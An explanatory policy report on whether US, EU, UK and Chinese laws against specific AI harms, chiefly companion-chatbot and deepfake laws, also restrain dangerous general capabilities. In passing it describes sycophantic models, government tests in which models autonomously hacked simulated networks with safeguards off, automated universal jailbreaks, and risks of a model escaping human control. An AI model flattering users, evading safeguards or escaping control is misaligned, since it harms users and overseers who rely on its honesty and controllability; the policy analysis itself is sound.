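# Do laws against specific present AI harms also restrain dangerous general capabilities?

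## What the question asks and which parts of an AI product a law can reach

Governments mostly regulate artificial intelligence (AI) one harm at a time. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them. The subjects ranged from deepfakes to biased decision-making software. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, is a typical case. It covers companion chatbots, which sustain a human-like social or emotional relationship with a user. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not a person.

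In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a simulated company network with strong security controls. The model got in on every completed run without human help, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Some people hope that laws like California's will also restrain models like this one, and others fear they will.

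A reminder is a line of text that an app shows on a timer, so a developer can add it without changing the underlying model. A model that could break into a network before the law took effect could still do so afterward. Any influence on dangerous capabilities therefore has to be indirect. The law might cause a company to lose customers, and so have less money for research. It might give a regulator staff and powers that later turn out useful against larger risks, or change what legislators are willing to vote for next. Other laws on present harms require more than a reminder, and a few of those requirements do apply to the model itself.

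### Narrow harms, general capability and dangerous capability

A *narrow-harm law* is a law aimed at one specific present harm, such as sexual deepfakes, rather than at AI ability in general. *General capability* is ability that a model has across many tasks, such as reasoning, coding and working for a long time without supervision. *Dangerous capability* is ability that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as advanced hacking, help with biological weapons or the automation of AI research. A *spillover* is an effect that a narrow-harm law has on dangerous capabilities, or on the risk of catastrophe, when that effect is not the law's stated aim.

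General and dangerous capabilities overlap heavily. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI, after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, took the view that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, without explicit training for it. If that is right, the two ways to get a model that is worse at hacking are to slow the general gains or to remove hacking ability while keeping the model's other abilities. A law about how chatbots talk to teenagers does neither on its face.

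Developers' safety frameworks set out which AI abilities would call for extra precautions, and they largely agree on the list. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's framework covers similar ground, and in September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation, defined as changing people's beliefs or actions by deceptive or exploitative means. The frameworks also set thresholds. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

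Models have moved towards that threshold quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier test, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The November test, Zero Energy, was meant to last longer. AISI spent five months building it and did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168 per run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI considers this support for OpenAI's decision to rate the model Critical.

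The network had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, and AISI had the cyber safeguards switched off. The last condition matters most here because, without those safeguards, the test measured what the model can do and is a poor guide to what a customer could get out of the public version.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures general capability by *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, mostly in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

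Automated AI research is harder to measure because it happens inside companies. METR examined it at Anthropic with unusual access. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

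### The layers of an AI product

An AI product is made in stages, and a law can impose duties at any stage. We call these stages *layers*.

Building an AI product starts with chips, data and electric power. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, a developer uses the chips to process broad data and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In *post-training*, the next stage, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and decline some requests. This stage also adds capability, because the model gets better at work such as coding by practising on problems with checkable answers.

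The result is the model, which is a file of parameters. A company can keep the file on its own servers or publish it as an *open-weight model*, which anyone can run and alter. A developer that hosts its own model can add *safeguards*, which block or limit harmful output without removing the underlying ability. One example is a filter on users' requests. Another is a refusal trained into the model during post-training, which leaves the withheld knowledge in the model. The product is the service offered to customers, including its age checks, reminders, memory and price. Use is what a person does with the output.

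*Mapping AI Policy* instead divides the field by actor, from chip designers through cloud companies and model developers to end users, and notes that rules become less selective the earlier in this chain they apply. A limit on chips constrains medical research as much as weapons research because both use the same chips. Rules on deployers and users can target a single activity, but someone then has to monitor what people do, which is difficult at scale.

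A narrow-harm law would restrain general capability by being blunt, which careful legislators try to avoid. The primer advises them to identify the harm precisely and to put the duty on whoever is best placed to prevent it. For most present harms, a legislator who followed that advice would write a rule for a product or a use rather than for pretraining.

### Why developers make the cheapest compliant change

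A statute sets a duty, and the company decides how to meet it. The *cheapest compliant change* is the least costly way for a developer to do so, counting engineering time, lost sales, a worse product and any remaining risk of a penalty. The table gives one example duty for each layer, some real and some illustrative.

| Layer | Example duty | Cheapest compliant change | Effect on general capability |
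|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Do not buy advanced chips without a licence | Use weaker chips, or train more efficiently | Possibly a real reduction |
| Pretraining | Keep a listed kind of material out of the training data | Filter out those documents and train on the rest | Small |
| Post-training | Do not encourage self-harm | Train on examples of better replies | Little or none |
| Model | Publish a safety framework for very large models | Write and publish the document | None |
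| Safeguards | Do not produce sexual images of real people without their consent | Filter requests and images | None |
| Product | Remind young users that the chatbot is not human | Add a timed message | None |
| Use | Do not publish intimate deepfakes of others | Nothing, since the duty falls on the user | None |

The last column is mostly empty because customers pay for general capability, and a developer usually sells one underlying model for many purposes. If a company weakened its model's reasoning to fix how it talks to teenagers, the model would also become worse for programmers and lawyers. A filter costs far less. So a law will usually lower general capability only if no cheaper change at the product or safeguard layer satisfies the law.

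We can therefore test a particular statute by listing the changes that would satisfy the duty and checking whether any of them leaves general capability alone. If one does, the developer will probably choose it. The list should also include leaving the market and breaking the law, which legislators tend to forget. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that a company may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business, and that a large one deters only if detection is reasonably likely.

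The primer also discusses a similar-sounding principle from tort law, the *least-cost avoider*. Under this principle, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply *ought* to bear the duty, whereas the cheapest compliant change is a prediction about what the party will do once it has the duty. The two ideas overlap, because a court or legislature that follows the tort principle has already looked for where prevention costs least.

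This prediction about incentives could fail, and it is weakest for open-weight models. Once a developer has published the parameters, it no longer controls any product layer, and anyone who runs the model can remove the filters. If a law made the developer responsible for what others later did with the model, adding a timed message would not help, and the developer would have to change the model or keep it private.

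Even then, the change may be quite selective. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models, which biologists use to predict and design proteins, whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data. The filtering worked and was selective, though someone who wanted the ability back might restore it with further training. Protein models are specialised tools, so the result may not carry over to a general chatbot. Still, it suggests that a law can reach pretraining and leave most of a model's abilities unchanged.

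Vague laws are another exception. A company that cannot tell how much caution a court will demand may go well beyond the minimum. *Mapping AI Policy* warns that heavy content restrictions and unclear liability could produce models that refuse to discuss complex or sensitive topics. Users would complain, but refusals are a safeguard, and a model that refuses more often can be as capable as before.

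### Building less, releasing less, or making the same model safer

People who claim that a law "restrains AI" may have any of three effects in mind, and the differences between them are large.

The developer may build less capability by shrinking, delaying or cancelling a training run. This is the strongest effect because it affects every danger, including those that arise inside the company before anyone outside has seen the model.

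The developer may instead build the same model and release less of it, by keeping the parameters private or by selling access only to vetted customers. This prevents many people from using the model for hacking. It does not restrain automated AI research, since the speed-up that METR examined at Anthropic comes from the company's own use of AI. The benefit also shrinks as other developers catch up. In 2026 AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that the finding does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability. If they do, withholding a model delays wide access to similar abilities only by months.

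A model may also become safer while its capabilities and release stay the same. GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards on has the same parameters as the model that AISI tested with them off. The benefit depends on how well the safeguards hold. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These are inputs that get past a system's safeguards on many different requests. Safeguards against outside users also offer limited protection if someone steals the parameters, or if the danger comes from the model's own conduct during internal work.

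Which effect matters most depends on the catastrophe in question. Restricted access and good filters can give real protection against a terrorist using a chatbot to develop a dangerous virus. They do almost nothing to keep automated research from outrunning human control. Preventing that would require developers to build less or to find a way of making the model itself trustworthy. Many disagreements about whether consumer laws "help with AI risk" are probably disagreements about which catastrophe to worry about.

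A law can also make matters worse. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, rules that bind only established companies may push activity towards less scrupulous providers if new companies can enter the market easily, and an unenforced rule can be worse than no rule because it creates an illusion of oversight. The primer's example from the input layer is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose efficient training methods may be an unintended result of American limits on chip exports. Those limits were meant to hold capability back, but they gave DeepSeek's researchers a reason to find ways to achieve it with less computing power.

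In each of these cases, the law's effect is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without it. OpenAI has other reasons to block hacking requests, including its reputation and its published framework. If it tightens its filters in the month after a chatbot statute takes effect, the timing is only weak evidence that the statute caused the change.

### What laws aimed directly at catastrophic risk require

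A few laws explicitly address dangerous capabilities, and they are a useful comparison for laws against specific harms. None of them limits how capable a model may be. The US laws rely on disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends that choice for California, New York and Illinois, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. A *frontier model* usually means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, but the statute uses a proxy for capability, training with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the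 state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its duty to publish a framework uses the same language as California's, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that one of three causes leads to a single incident that kills or seriously injures over fifty people or destroys property worth over $1 billion. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) lists the causes as expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

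Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The attorney general can sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue.

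The version of the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is a direct limit on release. Caitlin Andrews of the privacy association IAPP reports that pressure from the technology industry led to a final text with lighter requirements, close to California's. Illinois has its own frontier law, SB 315, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

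The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then test the model, including by simulated attack, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The duty to mitigate can require more than publishing a document, but a developer can often meet it with safeguards, so the cheapest-change test applies here too. The EU's voluntary code of practice names four risks for providers to examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

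## Companion chatbot laws

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. They share a few basic duties, and California's SB 243 is short enough to go through in full. For each duty, we can see which layer of the product the law affects by looking at the easiest way to comply.

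### SB 243, duty by duty

The duties fall on the *operator*, meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. A company that only rents out a model is probably not the operator of the products others build with it. The law therefore applies directly to the product, and affects the model only if an operator has to change the model to comply.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Both duties concern only the product, and operators can meet them with a label on the screen and one more line of text.

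The self-harm duty is more demanding. An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing suicidal or self-harm content, and it must publish the details. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must refer them to a crisis line. The statute lets the operator choose how to comply. It could add a safeguard such as a classifier, a small separate model that reads the conversation and triggers a message with the hotline number. It could also use post-training to make the main model handle such conversations better.

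Three further duties apply when the operator *knows* that a user is a minor. It must tell the user that they are talking to AI, show the three-hourly reminder, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. An operator can meet these duties with filters and timed messages. The duties don't apply if the operator never learns the user's age, so their reach depends on what counts as knowing. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, expects one of the main sources of that knowledge to be the age signals that another California law requires app stores to pass to developers.

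From July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must include how many times the crisis hotline message appeared in the previous year and the protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The statute bars any other information, so the office will not learn from these reports what the underlying model can do.

Finally, anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of $1,000 per violation or their actual loss, whichever is greater. This right doesn't belong to a particular layer, but it makes every other duty more expensive to neglect. If a court found one violation for each of 10,000 injured users, the minimum damages would be $10 million.

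Earlier versions of the bill went further. The one that the state Senate passed would have prohibited chatbots from manipulating user engagement, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*. An earlier draft also required third-party audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). The final law includes neither provision. Route Fifty's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* (2025) reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, switched from opposing the bill to supporting it after the changes, while child-safety groups that had backed the bill turned against it. The engagement rule would have changed how a model talks the most, since a model's habit of prolonging a conversation can come from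 its training.

California restored some of this a year later. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026), the law's requirements include child-safety risk assessments, independent audits, parental controls, and default limits of one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. Operators must also take measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support.

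That last duty governs how the chatbot talks, so an operator can't satisfy it with a timer. The operator could still avoid retraining the model by giving it standing written instructions for minors' accounts. The new law also leaves operators much less room to avoid their duties by not knowing which users are minors. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. An operator that chose the second option would change the product for adults too, but not the model's ability to reason or write code.

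### New York, China and Congress

New York enacted its companion law first, in its 2025–26 budget. The law had taken effect by November 2025, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and address self-harm. At the start of an interaction and every three hours after that, they must also tell users, both adults and children, that the chatbot is AI. The law's definition of a companion chatbot is slightly narrower than California's because, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, it refers to whether a chatbot retains a user's history and starts conversations unprompted.

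A much stricter New York bill passed the legislature in June 2026. According to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, it would forbid chatbots to simulate human relationships with children or encourage children to keep conversations secret. Operators would have to use age assurance, which means some method of establishing a user's age. In late August, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) still listed the bill as passed but not signed.

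China's draft rules would regulate more than the American laws do. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published them in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction. Like the American laws, the draft requires notices and reminders, with a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Providers would also have to intervene when a user shows signs of dependence and have a human take over a conversation about suicide. Services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a security assessment, and providers would have duties over their training data. A regulator with those powers could ask for changes to a model. But the draft covers only this kind of service, so a Chinese developer could train the same model for coding and sell it without the emotional features.

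In the US Congress, the strictest proposal is the GUARD Act, which would bar anyone under 18 from using AI companions. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026. The bill would also require age verification and make it a crime to create AI sexual content for minors, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Protecting Kids from GenAI* (2026). A company can comply with the ban most cheaply by checking ages and turning minors away, and it can then offer adults the same companion on the same model.

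The House passed a milder package on June 29, including the KIDS Act, which would require a reminder every three hours that a chatbot is not human. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the package's future was unclear because it differed from the Senate's versions. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, and several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

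Other senators have rival bills. John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a broad framework for child safety, privacy and parental control. A July bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

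A federal law could also weaken the state laws by preempting, or overriding, them. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) warns that the GUARD Act might do this, although the Trump administration has asked Congress not to preempt state child-protection rules.

### Which chatbots count as companions

SB 243 covers more than apps that people download for artificial friendship. It defines a companion chatbot as a system with adaptive, human-like responses that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. In ZwillGen's reading, the law will apply to many general-purpose language models, because the definition depends on capability rather than purpose. An assistant such as ChatGPT, which remembers earlier conversations and responds warmly to bad news, seems to qualify.

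The statute excludes bots used *only* for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance, along with some video-game characters and voice-activated speakers. It still covers most general assistants, because people also use them for personal conversation, and it might even cover a business tool. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* gives the example of a hotel's virtual concierge so likeable that guests keep talking to it and book a longer stay.

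The law more clearly excludes a coding agent, which writes and runs software with little supervision, if customers use it only for technical assistance. That exclusion is sensible for a statute about lonely teenagers, but it leaves out the product in which capabilities for hacking and automated research are easiest to use. The same model may run both the agent and the assistant, yet only the assistant's operator has duties under the law, and those duties concern suicide, sex and disclosure.

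Companies have tried to narrow the scope further. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho, all structured like a law that Oregon's legislature had just passed. Five of the six exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have let companies such as Google and Meta avoid the rules for some popular products. The bills also limited victims' ability to sue, in some cases leaving enforcement entirely to the state attorney general. Several applied the rules for children only if a company had firm knowledge of a user's age or the minor held an account.

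Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The similar wording suggests some coordination, but Transformer did not establish who wrote the exemptions, and Google did not respond to its questions. An official at the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen any model bill. The group complained that Hawaii's wording could force companies to verify ages and collect too much data.

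Governors later signed the Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho bills, and Arizona's governor vetoed the Arizona bill, according to Gluck and Fryc. Nebraska enacted chatbot rules through a different bill. The enacted laws may not contain all of the exemptions, since Colorado legislators were discussing amendments to remove them in March.

Exempting chatbots built into larger services, such as search engines or social networks, would leave out many of the places where young people use AI. A definition limited to dedicated companion apps would leave out still more, including ChatGPT, the product that Adam Raine used. It would also give these laws little bearing on frontier models, because the largest developers sell general assistants and a companion app can work well enough on a cheaper model.

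Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* shows which duties the company finds acceptable in federal law. It calls for evidence-backed interaction guidelines for minors, disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, bans on gamified rewards, and a protocol that pauses conversations about self-harm and directs the user to help. A developer could adopt nearly all of these at the product and safeguard layers. As Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* points out, the document reserves a new kind of regulator for frontier AI and leaves more familiar harms mainly to existing law. Under that division, different authorities would oversee how a company's model interacts with children and whether it can break into a network.

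### What developers changed

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after Raine's parents sued the company. These product settings let a parent link an account to a teenager's, set hours when the service is unavailable and turn off features such as memory. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which estimates from account information and behaviour whether a user is under 18 and applies stricter content rules if the user probably is. Age prediction may involve training a separate classifier, but the main model keeps its abilities, and an adult wrongly classified as under 18 can prove their age to get the usual service back.

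Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, took the most drastic step when it closed open-ended chat to minors by the end of November 2025. This changed who could use the product but left the adults' model as it was. In late 2024, the company had announced a separate version of its model for teenagers, with more conservative limits on romantic content. That changed the model, but only in tone and subject matter.

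Changes to reduce flattery and emotional dependence went further, because they altered the model's parameters and affected every user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it excessively agreeable, which researchers call *sycophancy*. The company traced part of the problem to a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In October 2025 it described further post-training that made ChatGPT less likely to encourage emotional reliance, and it added such reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model.

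Of these changes, reducing sycophancy is the most likely to matter for larger risks, because people will find it hard to supervise an AI that tells them what they want to hear. Reducing sycophancy makes a model somewhat safer to rely on but no less capable. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to do it, since programmers benefit from a model that points out mistakes.

The companion laws probably did not cause most of these changes. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update before either New York's or California's law took effect. Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children*, by policy analyst Dean Ball, attributes OpenAI's age detection, parental controls and content rules for minors to lawsuits. The laws may have more effect from now on by preventing companies from reversing the changes and requiring slower competitors to make them. Washington's law, which takes effect in 2027, is worth watching because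 Gluck and Fryc mark it as addressing sycophancy directly, and an operator would find it hard to meet such a duty with a pop-up.

OpenAI has meanwhile become more willing to negotiate over state rules. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes its talks over SB 1119 as a change in approach. OpenAI already predicts its users' ages, so it has less to fear from a law that requires every operator to determine them.

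### AB 1064 and the ballot measure

Two Californian proposals came closer to general capability than any companion law now in force. Both failed in their original form.

As introduced in 2025, AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, covered AI products that children were likely to use, whether or not they were companions. It would have required a safety audit before children used a product, under rules set by a new state board. In principle, an outside auditor would have tested general assistants and could have delayed their release.

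Such an audit might have delayed a product, but it was unlikely to restrain dangerous capabilities. To test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, an examiner will hold long conversations with it while posing as an unhappy teenager. The examiner would have no reason to ask the model to attack a computer network. If the product failed, the developer could release it to adults first and fix the teenagers' version later, and its own engineers could use the model throughout.

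State senators narrowed the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) to companion chatbots before the final vote, removing several provisions and types of product. The amended text prohibited making a companion chatbot available to children unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other listed behaviour. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, on the same day he signed SB 243. He warned that AB 1064 could amount to an unintended ban on minors' use of such products.

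The wording is about what a system *can* do, and any fluent language model can encourage self-harm if someone works hard enough to get around its safeguards. A strict court might therefore have found that no general assistant met the standard. Developers would have responded by excluding minors, as Character.AI did soon afterwards without a law requiring it, rather than by building less fluent models. When a rule about capability applies to only one group of customers, developers can easily avoid it by no longer serving that group.

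Adam's Law revived the idea of an audit. Operators must assess risks to children before releasing new products (Brinsa, *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*, 2026), and independent auditors check whether operators comply with the law. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the audit reports stay confidential, so outside researchers will not learn much from them about the models.

The other proposal was a ballot measure on chatbots. Common Sense Media, the child-safety group that had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI to propose it in early 2026. Other child-safety and civil society groups objected to the measure and to bypassing the legislature, and the partners halted the effort, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

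Ball noticed that the measure seemed broad enough to cover startups that make coding agents mainly for businesses, which he called "a silly and damaging outcome". A law about children would then have applied to the products most relevant to autonomous hacking, but its duties, such as age checks and parental controls, were designed for chatbots. A startup that sells to businesses could probably have complied by requiring customers to be adults. This would have added some expense and paperwork without making the agent any worse at finding flaws in software.

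In the same essay, Ball suggests a more direct connection between child safety and dangerous capability. Coding agents might soon let a teenager break into a school's network to see answer keys or grades, or into a classmate's smart-home devices, and Ball asks whether such tools are too powerful for unsupervised children. A law meant to prevent this would have to address hacking itself. Ball knew of no online child-safety advocate who had mentioned coding agents. One commenter replied that securing the network is the better remedy, because teenagers are not the only people who might attack a vulnerable school.

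### Whether minors move to open-weight models

Ball's main objection to strict child-safety laws is that some minors will switch to other services. If parents use mandatory controls to stop ChatGPT from doing homework, their children can turn to a website outside the United States that runs an open-weight model, which doesn't have to be the best available to write a passable school essay. That website has fewer protections and may have advertising and weak privacy, and the parents can no longer see what their child is doing. Ball concludes that in this case the law "has actively made things worse".

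The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, makes a related case in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). It argues that age verification is overly restrictive and inconveniences adults, and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. But the child in Ball's example is trying to escape parental controls, so ITIF's alternative does not avoid the problem.

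Ball does favour one simple law of this kind, which would require large AI companies to detect or verify age, restrict content for minors and offer parental controls. He argues that prudent companies already do these things for fear of lawsuits, but that others may ignore that threat, and a statute would set a baseline for every competitor. For children, this is a good reply to his own objection, because most teenagers will use whatever is familiar and convenient. A rule that binds the largest companies protects them even if a determined minority leaves. The size of that minority is unknown and probably depends on how irritating the rules are. Few people will leave because of a hotline message, but a ban on companions gives every teenager who wants one a reason to look abroad.

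The baseline applies to the companies that build frontier models, but they can comply through age checks, filters and changes to how their chatbots reply, so it gives them no reason to build less. Teenagers who leave those chatbots end up with models whose safeguards, including refusals to help with hacking, anyone can remove. The added danger is small, because those models are weaker than the best closed ones and most of these users only want help with homework or someone to talk to.

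## Deepfake laws

Companion laws mostly don't affect open-weight models, but deepfake laws can't easily avoid them, because anyone can download an image model, adjust it to undress people and sell the result as an app. If any narrow-harm law gives legislators a reason to restrict what developers may build or publish, it should be a deepfake law.

A *deepfake* is a realistic image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI, usually without the consent of the person it imitates. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024) describes the supply chain. A few developers train the models. Model providers, which include the developers and sites that host files for download, offer the models to the public, and cloud companies rent out computing power. Billions of people could then use the models to make a deepfake. A law can bind any of these groups, but one that binds developers is more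 likely to affect the model itself.

### Makers and platforms

Since February 2026 it has been a crime in the UK to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The main US federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, instead punishes people who knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Neither offence requires anything of a company that trains models.

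The TAKE IT DOWN Act also binds platforms. Since May 2026, sites that host users' content have had to remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. A platform can comply by using a request form, some moderators and software that recognises copies.

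That software usually relies on *hash matching*, which converts an image into a digital identifier and compares it with those of known images. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, has proposed recommending the technique to certain platforms, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery*. Hash matching helps against repeated uploads but can't recognise an image that nobody has reported yet.

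Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, tried to measure how much of this material escapes the existing European rules. They searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar content for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in such material or associated with it. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Most of the 50 were associated with the material rather than depicted in it. Only eight had manipulated images live on a site, and 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to links to image-generating tools.

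Shultz and colleagues argue that takedown rules act only after the harm is done and leave victims to find the images themselves. Also, the strongest European duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the material is on small and often offshore sites. They propose moving regulation "upstream" to app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. Most of these businesses distribute or finance AI tools but don't build them, so even these rules would mostly leave models unchanged. The exception is their proposal to extend the EU's ban on undressing apps to the misuse of open-weight models.

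### Marking duties and sites that host models

Some laws require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. The broadest is Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that systems on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply. The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

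This marking duty applies to general models, including language models. But a mark, like a companion chatbot's reminder, doesn't change what the model can do. The duty also applies only as far as marking is technically feasible. A company that wants certainty can sign a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission accepts as a way to show compliance, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

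Miotti and Wasil reject labels and watermarks as a solution to deepfakes. A woman who appears in a fake pornographic video suffers much of the same harm even if the video is labeled. They also cite Harvard researchers who concluded that a determined attacker will be able to remove any watermark.

California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems make. AB 853, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, extended the act to sites that offer model parameters or source code for download. From January 2027, these sites may not knowingly make available a generative system that does not embed the disclosures.

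AB 853 has probably come closer than any other American deepfake law to regulating the release of open-weight models, but its requirements are easy to meet. A developer can comply by publishing marking software along with the parameters. A host can comply by asking uploaders to confirm that their models mark their output, and removing a model when it learns otherwise. Someone who downloads the model can often delete the marking step. The law requires no disclosure for models that produce only text, so it gives hosts no reason to refuse to host an open-weight language model that is good at hacking.

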